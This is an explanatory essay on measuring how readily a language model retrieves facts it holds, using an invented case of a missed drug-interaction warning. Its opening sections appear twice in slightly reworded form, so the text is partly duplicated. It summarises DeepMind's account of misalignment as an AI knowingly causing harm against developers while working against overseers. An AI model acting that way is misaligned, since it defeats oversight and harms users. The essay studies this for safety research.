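# Measuring How Available a Language Model's Knowledge Is, and When to Say "The Model Knew"

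## Why "did the model know?" needs more than yes or no

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and products such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on one. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, from which it absorbs many facts, but a fact it has absorbed may not appear when someone needs it. The same model can state a fact correctly in one reply and omit it from another where it mattered more. *Availability* means how readily a fact that a model holds comes out, or affects what the model does, under stated conditions, and it is a matter of degree. People who work on AI safety have reason to measure it because some of their judgements about harm depend on whether an AI system "knew" something.

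An invented case shows the difficulty. A carer looks after a 78-year-old man who takes six medicines. She types their names and doses into an assistant that runs on a language model and asks for a daily timetable. The assistant drafts a tidy one, with drug A and drug B side by side at eight in the morning. Drug A thins the blood, and the man has taken it for years; drug B is an antibiotic that his doctor added that week. Together they can cause severe bleeding. The timetable carries no warning, and four days later the man is in hospital. An investigator then opens a fresh conversation with the same assistant and types, "What happens if someone takes drug A with drug B?" The reply describes the bleeding accurately and advises against the combination. (The patient, the drugs and every figure attached to this case are invented, here and wherever the case returns.)

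The man's family would say the assistant knew of the interaction, and would point to the investigator's transcript. The developer could answer that the fact played no visible part in the timetable. Both would be describing the same program accurately, and knowing how such a program produces a sentence helps explain how that is possible.

### How a model produces text

A model works with *tokens*, chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts the typical vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Whatever the model "knows" is stored in the weights, but an investigator can't look up drug A there as in a reference book and has to infer what they hold from what the model does.

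When a user submits a prompt, the model runs the tokens through its layers of arithmetic. This produces intermediate values called *activations*, which differ with every prompt, while the weights stay as training left them. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that" a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller shares to thousands of others. The software selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

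Models use several rules to select the next token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. *Sampling* picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts those probabilities before the token is picked. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. According to Barolo, most models use sampling with a temperature.

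Developers can also *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike changing the prompt or the temperature.

### What Google DeepMind means by "know"

In AI safety, whether a model knew its output would cause harm affects how the failure is classified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI and sorts the risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse begins with a user who intends harm, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems. Knowledge separates the other two. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. A harmful output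 is a *mistake* if the system did not know that the output would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend. (A mistake also involves a fairly short sequence of outputs, and the user must not have asked for the harm.) The paper's examples of mistakes include a system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance, and the real episode in which an AI system took a sarcastic remark for advice and recommended glue to hold the cheese on a pizza.

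The label matters because mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes with more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they plan for a system that may be working against its overseers, so they recommend closer oversight during training, monitoring, and limits on what the system can access.

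Much therefore depends on what "knowingly" means. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many definitions are possible and choose an "expansive notion of knowledge", which includes the training process as well as the system. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or its training. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the system's surroundings. Suppose an assistant makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the assistant. The harm depends on a circumstance outside the system, so the joke counts as a mistake. Shah and colleagues also give a medical example, in which practitioners often pass on important information by word of mouth, and a system with access only to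 the digital records may decide badly because it lacks that information.

At its broadest, the notion covers factors that a model cannot put into words. Such a factor still counts as an intrinsic reason, and in this sense the system "knows" it, if a *probe* could predict it from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Shah and colleagues compare this with unconscious bias, which can shape what a person does without the person being able to report it. They also include a model whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good.

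There is a sound argument for such a broad definition. An overseer who wants to rule out misalignment has to find every reason behind an output that the system itself could contain, and a definition limited to what the system can articulate would miss the hidden ones. But the broad definition fits the medication case poorly. No fact like the funeral was missing, because the carer typed in both drug names, and the investigator found that the weights hold the fact that the drugs interact. A probe could quite possibly have detected the interaction in the activations while the assistant was drafting. A literal reader would then say that the assistant knew, though most people would call the omission a slip. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, but in the obvious sense the assistant had the information and still left it out of the timetable.

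The trouble, I would suggest to anyone applying the definition, is the phrase "in principle".

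## Why "did the model know?" needs more than yes or no

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and products such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on one. Developers train the program on an enormous body of writing, from which it absorbs many facts. But a model may not produce a fact it has absorbed when someone needs it. It can state the fact correctly in reply to one question and leave it out of another reply where it mattered more. *Availability* means how readily a fact that a model holds comes out, or affects what the model does, under stated conditions. It is a matter of degree. People who work on AI safety have a practical reason to measure it, because some of their judgements about harm depend on whether an AI system "knew" something.

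An invented case shows the difficulty. A carer looks after a 78-year-old man who takes six medicines. She types their names and doses into an assistant that runs on a language model and asks for a daily timetable. The assistant drafts a tidy one, with drug A and drug B side by side at eight in the morning. Drug A thins the blood, and the man has taken it for years; drug B is an antibiotic that his doctor added that week. Together they can cause severe bleeding. The timetable carries no warning, and four days later the man is in hospital. An investigator then opens a fresh conversation with the same assistant and types, "What happens if someone takes drug A with drug B?" The reply describes the bleeding accurately and advises against the combination. (The patient, the drugs and every figure attached to this case are invented, here and wherever the case returns.)

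The man's family would point to the investigator's transcript as evidence that the assistant knew of the interaction. The developer could answer that this fact played no visible part in the timetable. Both would be describing the same program accurately, and knowing how such a program produces a sentence helps explain why.

### How a model produces text

A model works with *tokens*, chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, gives the typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and whatever the model "knows" is stored in them. An investigator has to infer what the weights hold from what the model does, because nobody can look up drug A in them as in a reference book.

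When a user submits a prompt, the model runs the tokens through its layers of arithmetic. The intermediate values are called *activations*. They change from prompt to prompt, but the weights, which were set in training, do not. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that" a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. The software selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

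One selection rule, *greedy decoding*, always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Another, *sampling*, draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. According to Barolo, most models use sampling with a temperature.

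Developers can also train a finished model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. This is called *fine-tuning*, and it changes the model's weights, unlike a new prompt or temperature.

### What Google DeepMind means by "know"

In AI safety, whether the assistant knew matters for more than the choice of words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, sorts the risks into four areas. Misuse begins with a user who intends harm, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems. The other two areas, misalignment and mistakes, differ in what the system knows. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. A harmful output is a *mistake* if the system did not know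 that it would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. A mistake must also involve a fairly short sequence of outputs, and the user must not have asked for the harm. For example, a system running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Another example is an AI system's advice to add glue to a pizza so that the cheese sticks, which it took from a sarcastic source and presented as serious.

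The label matters because mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes with more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Because a misaligned system may be working against its overseers, they recommend closer oversight during training, monitoring, and limits on what the system can access.

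Much therefore depends on what "knowingly" means. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many definitions are possible and choose an "expansive notion of knowledge", which covers the training process as well as the system. They count behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or its training. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the surroundings. For example, an assistant might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, without having been told that the user is at a funeral. The harm depends on a circumstance outside the system, so the joke counts as a mistake. Shah and colleagues also give a medical example, in which practitioners often pass on important information by word of mouth, so a system with access only to the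 digital records may make bad decisions.

The notion is broadest where it covers factors that a model cannot put into words. Such a factor still counts as an intrinsic reason, and the system "knows" it in this sense, if a probe could predict it from the model's activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. Shah and colleagues compare this with unconscious bias, which can shape what people do even though they cannot report it. They also include a model whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good.

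There is a sound argument for such breadth. An overseer who wants to rule out misalignment has to find every reason for an output that the system could contain, and a definition limited to what the system can articulate would miss the hidden ones. But the medication case is hard to classify under the broad definition. No fact like the funeral was missing, because the carer typed in both drug names, and the investigator found that the weights apparently hold the fact that the drugs interact. A probe could quite possibly have detected the interaction in the activations while the assistant was drafting. If so, the assistant knew on a literal reading of the definition, though most people would call the omission a slip. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, but the assistant had the information in the obvious sense and still left it out of the timetable.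 The difficulty comes from the words "in principle", because a factor either is or is not predictable in principle, regardless of how easily the model could have used it.

### Why one reply is weak evidence

The investigator put one question and received one reply. How much the investigator can learn from that reply depends partly on the selection rule, which can change how often a warning appears even when the weights and the request stay the same. Suppose that once the timetable is complete, the model gives 90% probability to the token that ends the response and 10% to "Warning", and that a note opening with "Warning" always goes on to describe the interaction. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the case.) Under greedy decoding, the warning never appears, however often the carer repeats her request. Under sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, it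 appears in one response out of ten. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so the warning's probability falls to about 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 25% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *Large Language Models* (2026) states this limit formally.

Greedy decoding can also hide a fact that the model would usually produce. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to ending the response and 20% each to "Warning", "Caution" and "Note". Greedy decoding ends the response, although six samples in ten would carry some kind of alert. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, not that of the whole sequence. Sampling has a different problem in long texts, because each token becomes part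 of the input for the next one. With a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and it affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow. An early quirk in the layout of the timetable might have made a later warning more or less likely.

A model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The prompts in the medication case differ far more. The investigator named two drugs and asked what they do together, while the carer named six, which make fifteen possible pairs, and did not ask about any of the pairs.

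A right answer can also be luck. If the investigator had asked a yes-or-no question about whether the combination is dangerous, a model with no information about either drug would be right half the time by picking at random, and every time if it leaned towards "yes" on any question about danger. The investigator's open question is much harder to get right by chance. Philosophers generally don't count a lucky guess as knowledge, but for different reasons. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief at all, while Robert Nozick considers it a belief without justification.

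### What philosophers and computer scientists mean by "know"

Fierro and colleagues compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge with the way researchers use the word for language models, and surveyed people in both fields. In the table, "agree" means a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and "disagree" means a 1 or 2. For a model, "belief" means high confidence in a statement relative to its alternatives.

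| Definition | Condition for a model to know a fact | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | The fact is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | The fact is true, the model believes it, and there is some justification for the belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
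| Knowledge as a basic concept (Timothy Williamson) | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The fact is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive success (J. L. Austin) | The model probably believes the fact and the relevant facts that follow from it | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

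Research practice fits these definitions loosely. In a common method, which goes back to Petroni and colleagues in 2019, researchers credit a model with a fact if it correctly fills the blank in at least one wording of a sentence. Fierro and colleagues place this nearest to true belief or predictive success, but object that most such work doesn't test the related facts that both definitions require. Some researchers who edit facts inside models do test them. After changing the team that a footballer plays for, they check whether the league and the country have changed too. Nobody yet has a settled way to test a model for intellectual virtue, the definition with the most support among philosophers.

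Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge, as Fierro and colleagues showed in a small demonstration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model output "yes" when asked whether platypuses are mammals, "no" when asked whether mammals lay eggs, and "yes" when asked whether platypuses lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts the first. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under true belief, which requires consistency. It does know under justified true belief, because it produced a correct rationale when prompted to explain step by step. It also knows under predictive success, because the rule that mammals do not lay eggs holds in most cases. The demonstration covered only one fact and used greedy decoding, so it does not show how often the definitions give different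 verdicts.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When asked in 2024 whether language models currently have knowledge, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of the computer scientists. More respondents thought such models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages may not represent either profession. Still, people within each field disagreed enough that a writer who says only that "the model knew" cannot assume readers will agree on what that means.

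Even if researchers agreed on a definition of knowledge, they would still have to decide how much confidence counts as "high confidence" before they could answer yes or no. When Fierro and colleagues formalise predictive success, they require the probability that the model believes the related facts to exceed some threshold, and suggest 0.95 as an example.

### Measuring before judging

It therefore seems better to measure how available a fact is before deciding whether the model knew it. A *knowledge threshold* is the level of availability from which we say, for a stated purpose, that the model knew. A court and a safety team may have reason to set it at different levels. At a minimum, the fact must be *encoded*, meaning that the model's weights hold it. We can tell that a fact is encoded if the model reproduces it under at least one favourable condition. Unless the model was right by luck,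 the investigator's transcript establishes that the fact about drugs A and B was encoded.

Beyond the minimum, three quantities can be measured. *Retrieval probability* is the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt, at given settings, states the fact or uses it correctly. *Elicitation effort* is what someone must add before the model produces the fact reliably, whether further attempts, reasoning, hints or more training. *Prompt distance* is how much a prompt differs from the conditions in which the model learned the fact, in wording, direction, reasoning steps or task. For example, a request for a timetable of six medicines is presumably much farther from a textbook entry on drug A than the investigator's question is.

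## Retrieval probability: how often the fact comes out when the model is sampled

Retrieval probability depends on the prompt and the settings, so a claim such as "the model retrieves the interaction 90% of the time" means little without the question and the temperature. Calculating the figure exactly would require scoring every response the model could generate, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and averaging the scores, weighting each by the response's probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the same quantity for harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and calls it the *elicitation probability*.

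There are too many possible responses to list, so an investigator has to estimate the retrieval probability from a sample. The investigator fixes the prompt and settings, generates *n* responses, grades each one, and reports the fraction that contain the fact, with an interval for the sampling uncertainty. Each response has to come from a fresh conversation. Otherwise the earlier responses become part of the prompt, and a model that has already mentioned the bleeding will probably mention it again.

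### Estimating the rate in the medication case

So far the investigator has one reply. Suppose the investigator asks the direct question 100 times and 90 replies name the interaction, then submits the carer's original request 100 times and 4 drafts include the warning. The estimated retrieval probabilities are 90% and 4%, even though the fact and the model's weights are the same.

For the interval, a good choice is the one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use for direct sampling. If *p̂* is the observed fraction, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

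(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 90 successes in 100 this gives an interval of about 83% to 94%, and for 4 in 100 about 1.6% to 9.8%. The two intervals are far apart, so sampling chance does not explain the difference between asking and drafting. But the drafting rate is still uncertain, since the top of its interval is about six times the bottom. Sixteen warnings in 400 drafts would leave the estimate at 4% and narrow the interval to between 2.5% and 6.4%. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), works badly for rare outcomes. After 100 failures in 100 samples, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed.

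### Temperature, graders and luck

Under greedy decoding, the retrieval probability for one prompt can only be 0 or 1, while under sampling it can take any value from 0 to 1 and changes with the temperature. Many systems also use *top-k sampling*, which discards all but the *k* most likely tokens at each step. If *k* is 40 and every token that could start a warning ranks below 40th, no warning can start at that point, however many drafts the investigator collects. No single setting suits every purpose, but for a past incident the relevant settings are those the assistant was running at the time.

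The measured probability also depends on how answers are graded. Researchers often count an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly, which is simple but strict. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, read 100 answers that this rule had marked wrong. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. That error rate is tolerable for questions with answers of a few words. A timetable is harder to grade, because someone has to decide whether "check with your pharmacist before starting a new antibiotic" counts as stating the interaction.

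False credit inflates the observed rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a lenient grader passes 2% of the drafts that contain no real warning. This would raise a true rate of 4% to an observed rate of about 6%, an increase of about half, but would raise a true rate of 90% only to 90.2%.

A model can guess correctly, so even a perfect grader will sometimes credit it with a fact it didn't retrieve. If the model retrieves the fact with probability *r* and otherwise picks at random from *k* options, it is right with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. A score of 90% on yes-or-no questions then implies an *r* of 80%. But models seldom guess evenly, and a control experiment is more convincing than a formula. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports one from a study of how often models reproduce their training data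 word for word. It compared 10,000 emails from the training data with 10,000 the model had never seen. Given 500,000 attempts at each email, the model had a 90% chance of reproducing the text for 4.4% of the training emails, but for only 0.3% of the unseen ones.

In the medication case, the investigator could run a similar control by replacing drug B with an antibiotic that does not interact with drug A and collecting another 100 drafts. If four of those also include a bleeding warning, the model probably adds such warnings to a few timetables regardless of which drugs they list, and the original four warnings are not evidence of retrieval.

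### Four grades of "known"

Gekhman and colleagues graded facts to find out whether fine-tuning a model on facts new to it makes it *hallucinate*, that is, give false answers to questions it could previously answer. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions drawn from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" Each prompt began with four solved examples of the same kind of question. Because the choice of examples affected the answers, they drew ten sets of examples for each question. For each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, or 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all.

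Gekhman and colleagues then sorted the facts into four grades. A fact is *highly known* (24% of their facts) if all ten greedy answers are correct, and *maybe known* (23%) if only some are. It is *weakly known* (17%) if no greedy answer is correct but at least one sampled answer is, and *unknown* (36%) if all 170 answers are wrong. For example, PaLM 2-S always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. It never gave "journalist" as Scott McGrew's occupation under greedy decoding, but sometimes did when sampled.

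The grades predicted how accurately the model answered after fine-tuning, at least for one model and short questions. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a natural mixture of facts, stopped when its performance peaked, and tested it on different facts that they had graded beforehand. It answered 98% of the highly known questions correctly, 68% of the maybe known, 14% of the weakly known and 2% of the unknown. When they graded facts using prompts built from fewer than ten sets of examples, the fine-tuned model got more of the supposedly unknown questions right, which suggests that a smaller test mislabels facts the model does hold.

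The boundary between weakly known and unknown facts is the least reliable. One right answer in 160 samples may be a guess, although Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. Some questions are also easier to guess than others. Among their training questions, only 5% of those asking which country something is in were classified as unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where someone was born. Part of that gap may be because there are few countries to choose from and names often reveal the right one.

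Later researchers have adapted the scheme. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) study what a model does when a passage in the prompt contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. They draw 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and set cut-offs at 0.85 and 0.30. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collect only six answers per question, one greedy and five sampled, and concentrate on the facts that come out in all six or in none.

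| | Original scheme | 32-sample variant | Six-answer variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 10 greedy and 160 sampled, from 10 prompts | 32 sampled | 1 greedy and 5 sampled |
| Highly known | All greedy answers correct | At least 85% correct | All six correct |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers correct | 30% to just under 85% correct | One to five correct (a single middle group) |
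| Weakly known | No greedy answer correct, some sampled answers correct | Above zero but under 30% correct | In the same middle group |
| Unknown | No answer correct | No answer correct | No answer correct |

"Unknown" can therefore mean different things depending on the number of samples. If a fact has a true retrieval probability of 4%, the chance that 32 independent samples all miss it is 0.96³², or 27%, and the 32-sample variant would then label it unknown. With 160 samples, the chance is about 0.1%.

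### What could justify a cut-off

Zhou and colleagues give no argument for their cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.30. With 32 samples, "at least 0.85" means 28 or more correct answers, and the 95% interval for 28 out of 32 runs from about 72% to 95%, so a fact that barely earns the top grade could easily belong in the one below. They do show that their grades track behaviour. As the errors in the passage became more blatant, models quickly stopped following it on highly known questions, but still followed it more than 70% of the time on weakly known and unknown ones. This supports using grades but gives no reason to prefer 0.85 to 0.80 or any other nearby cutoff.

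In the original scheme, "always" and "never" depend on how many prompts and samples the researchers try, even though nobody had to choose a number to define them. A fact loses the top grade if the model fails on an additional prompt, and it leaves the bottom grade if an additional sample is correct. A cut-off of 0.85 has the advantage of staying fixed while more sampling brings the estimate closer to the true rate.

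A cutoff between known and unknown facts would be easier to defend if few facts fell near it. Simhi and colleagues found something like this with three open models and two sets of trivia questions, where only 3% to 5% of the questions got between one and five correct answers out of six. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) avoids the middle by keeping only highly known and unknown facts. But 40% of the facts in the original study were maybe known or weakly known. The models and questions differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the original study's ten prompts and 170 answers also leave far more room for a mixed result than the one prompt format and six answers that Simhi and colleagues used.

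A model can still get a question wrong after a full score. When Simhi and colleagues reworded the prompts around questions on which models had scored six out of six, the models gave wrong answers in about 4% to 14% of cases. Some of the reworded prompts explicitly asked for accurate answers.

The other way to justify a cut-off is by its purpose. Researchers choosing facts to fine-tune on can pick the cut-off that gives the best model. Someone who wants to say that an assistant "knew" about a dangerous combination has to weigh the harm of saying so wrongly against the harm of failing to say so when it is true, and 32 answers to trivia questions don't measure either harm.

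### How many attempts it takes

Another way to measure retrieval is to ask how many attempts it takes for a fact to appear once. Hayes and colleagues developed this idea for *extraction*, which means getting a model to reproduce a piece of its training data. The usual test gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether greedy decoding produces the ending exactly. Hayes and colleagues replace this single attempt with *(n, p)-discoverable extraction*, which counts a text as extractable if *n* independent attempts have a probability of at least *p* of producing the ending at least once.

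The relation between the two numbers follows from the probability of failure. Let *p_z* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p_z*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p_z*)ⁿ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p_z*)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at least *p* and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *p_z*).

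Hayes and colleagues show how sampling differs from greedy decoding with a text from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and compared its continuation with the next 50. The right token ranked first for 36 steps. At the next step it ranked second, so greedy decoding chose another token and never returned to the original text. Every later token would have ranked first if the model had produced the right token at that step. Sampling from the top 40 tokens at a temperature of 1 reproduces all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%, so it takes about six attempts on average (1/0.162). The chance of at least one success in six attempts is 65%. For a 95% chance, the formula gives log(0.05)/log(0.838), or 17 attempts.

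Greedy decoding misses much of what sampling can extract. It reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from Pythia 2.8B's training data, while repeated sampling could eventually reproduce 9%. It can also misrank models by how much text can be extracted from them. Greedy decoding extracted more text from Pythia 1B than from the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts. However, greedy decoding can make extraction with few attempts look easier than it is. If an email counts as extracted only when sampling has at least an even chance of producing it, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per email to reach the greedy rate.

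For an exact text, the investigator can compute *p_z* without sampling, by feeding the text to the model once and multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. This shortcut depends on the model writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to models that fill in blanks in a varying order, and averages over several passes because a single pass is no longer reliable. The shortcut also fails for most facts, such as a warning about drugs A and B, because they can be worded in so many ways that the investigator has to sample answers and grade them.

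Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values for *n* and *p*. They argue that what counts as reasonably extractable depends on the text. A developer might accept a model that readily reproduces a stock phrase, but not one that reproduces someone's personal details once in a thousand attempts. They suggest that a developer could start from the number of attempts an attacker can make, and ensure that extraction takes more. The formula converts a retrieval probability into a number of attempts, but someone still has to decide how many attempts matter.

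### Would one mention in 74 drafts mean that the assistant knew?

At a retrieval probability of 90%, two direct questions are enough for a 95% chance of hearing about the interaction at least once. At 4%, the carer's request would take 74 independent drafts (log(0.05)/log(0.96), rounded up). That number is uncertain, because the ends of the interval, 9.8% and 1.6%, correspond to 29 and 190 drafts.

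The man's family might argue that if a warning is almost certain to appear at least once in 74 drafts, the assistant must have known it when it wrote the one it sent. This argument has some merit, because the weights and the prompt were the same for every draft and only the random choice of tokens differed. If knowledge means what the weights hold, it would be strange to say that the model knew about the interaction in the four drafts that mentioned it but not in the other 96.

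But the argument supports the 4% figure, because every draft starts from the same point and has a 4% chance of containing the warning. The 95% is the chance that at least one of 74 drafts contains it, and the carer received only one draft. Also, almost anything will appear in a large enough batch. A statement with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draft has a 95% chance of turning up within about three million drafts. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, including the false statement that drugs A and B are safe together. If the family's test set no limit on the number of drafts, the assistant would count as knowing that the combination was dangerous and also as "knowing" that it was safe.

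Repeated attempts make sense in Hayes and colleagues' setting because an attacker can make them and can often check the results, for example by trying each candidate credit card number until one works. The carer had no reason to request 74 timetables. If she had, about three would have included the warning, which might have sent her to a pharmacist, but she would have been doing the assistant's job. The developer, however, could have made the assistant write many drafts and compare them before sending one. The figure of 74 gives some idea of how many drafts that would have taken. The retrieval probability for the draft actually sent is 4%, so anyone who says on that basis that the assistant knew has set the knowledge threshold at 4% or lower.

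### When the fact almost never appears

Suppose the investigator had drawn 1,000 drafts and found no warning. A true rate of *q* would produce that result with probability (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. Zero successes in 1,000 samples therefore rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of samples approximates this limit. The result also would not show that the weights lack the fact, since a model can fail to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts and still rank it above wrong answers when someone presents it.

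Rates this low matter when many people use a system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, something that happens once in a million responses happens thousands of times a day. Direct sampling is a poor way to measure such rates. Liu and colleagues estimate that an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples to measure, nearly all of which show nothing of interest. Researchers developed alternatives to direct sampling mainly for unsafe or otherwise unusual output, but the arithmetic is the same for a fact that a model rarely retrieves.

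One alternative, *importance sampling*, draws samples from an altered distribution in which the rare outcome is common. It corrects for the alteration by weighting each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered distribution. If a particular draft with a warning is 50 times as likely under the altered distribution, it counts as one-fiftieth of a draft. Dorman and colleagues use this method to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They generate samples by cutting a story at some point, having the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the change by a rule that favours hard-to-read text.

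Liu and colleagues leave the model's distribution unchanged. Their method pauses many half-written responses at intervals, groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare outcome, and makes extra copies from the promising groups while dropping some of the rest. Each response has a weight, which is adjusted after copying or dropping so that every group keeps its total. Imagine 100 half-written timetables with a weight of 0.01 each, of which two have begun a section on precautions. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and keeps 50 of the others, which now weigh 0.0196 each. If ten of the copies go on to warn of the interaction and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. A direct sample of 100 drafts would probably have contained no warning.

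Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however one forms the groups. Poor grouping only makes it noisier. They use the model's activations to judge which responses are promising, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on several safety-related tasks. An outside investigator with only a chat window could not use this version of the method, because it requires control over generation and access to the activations.

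Jones and colleagues address cases where only rare prompts are likely to elicit an output. They estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. After the transformation −log(−log *p*), these values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, a line fitted to ten points is fragile, and the test prompts have to resemble those that users will send. The method is better suited to testing whether a fact is encoded, since one favourable prompt is enough to show that, than to predicting what the assistant would do with the carer's particular request.

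Estimators also err in different directions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on small models, estimating how often random inputs would make a given token the model's top choice, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and estimated zero. Another method, which recombined pieces of the model's activations, avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased and usually scored best when errors in both directions were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombining method could score best.

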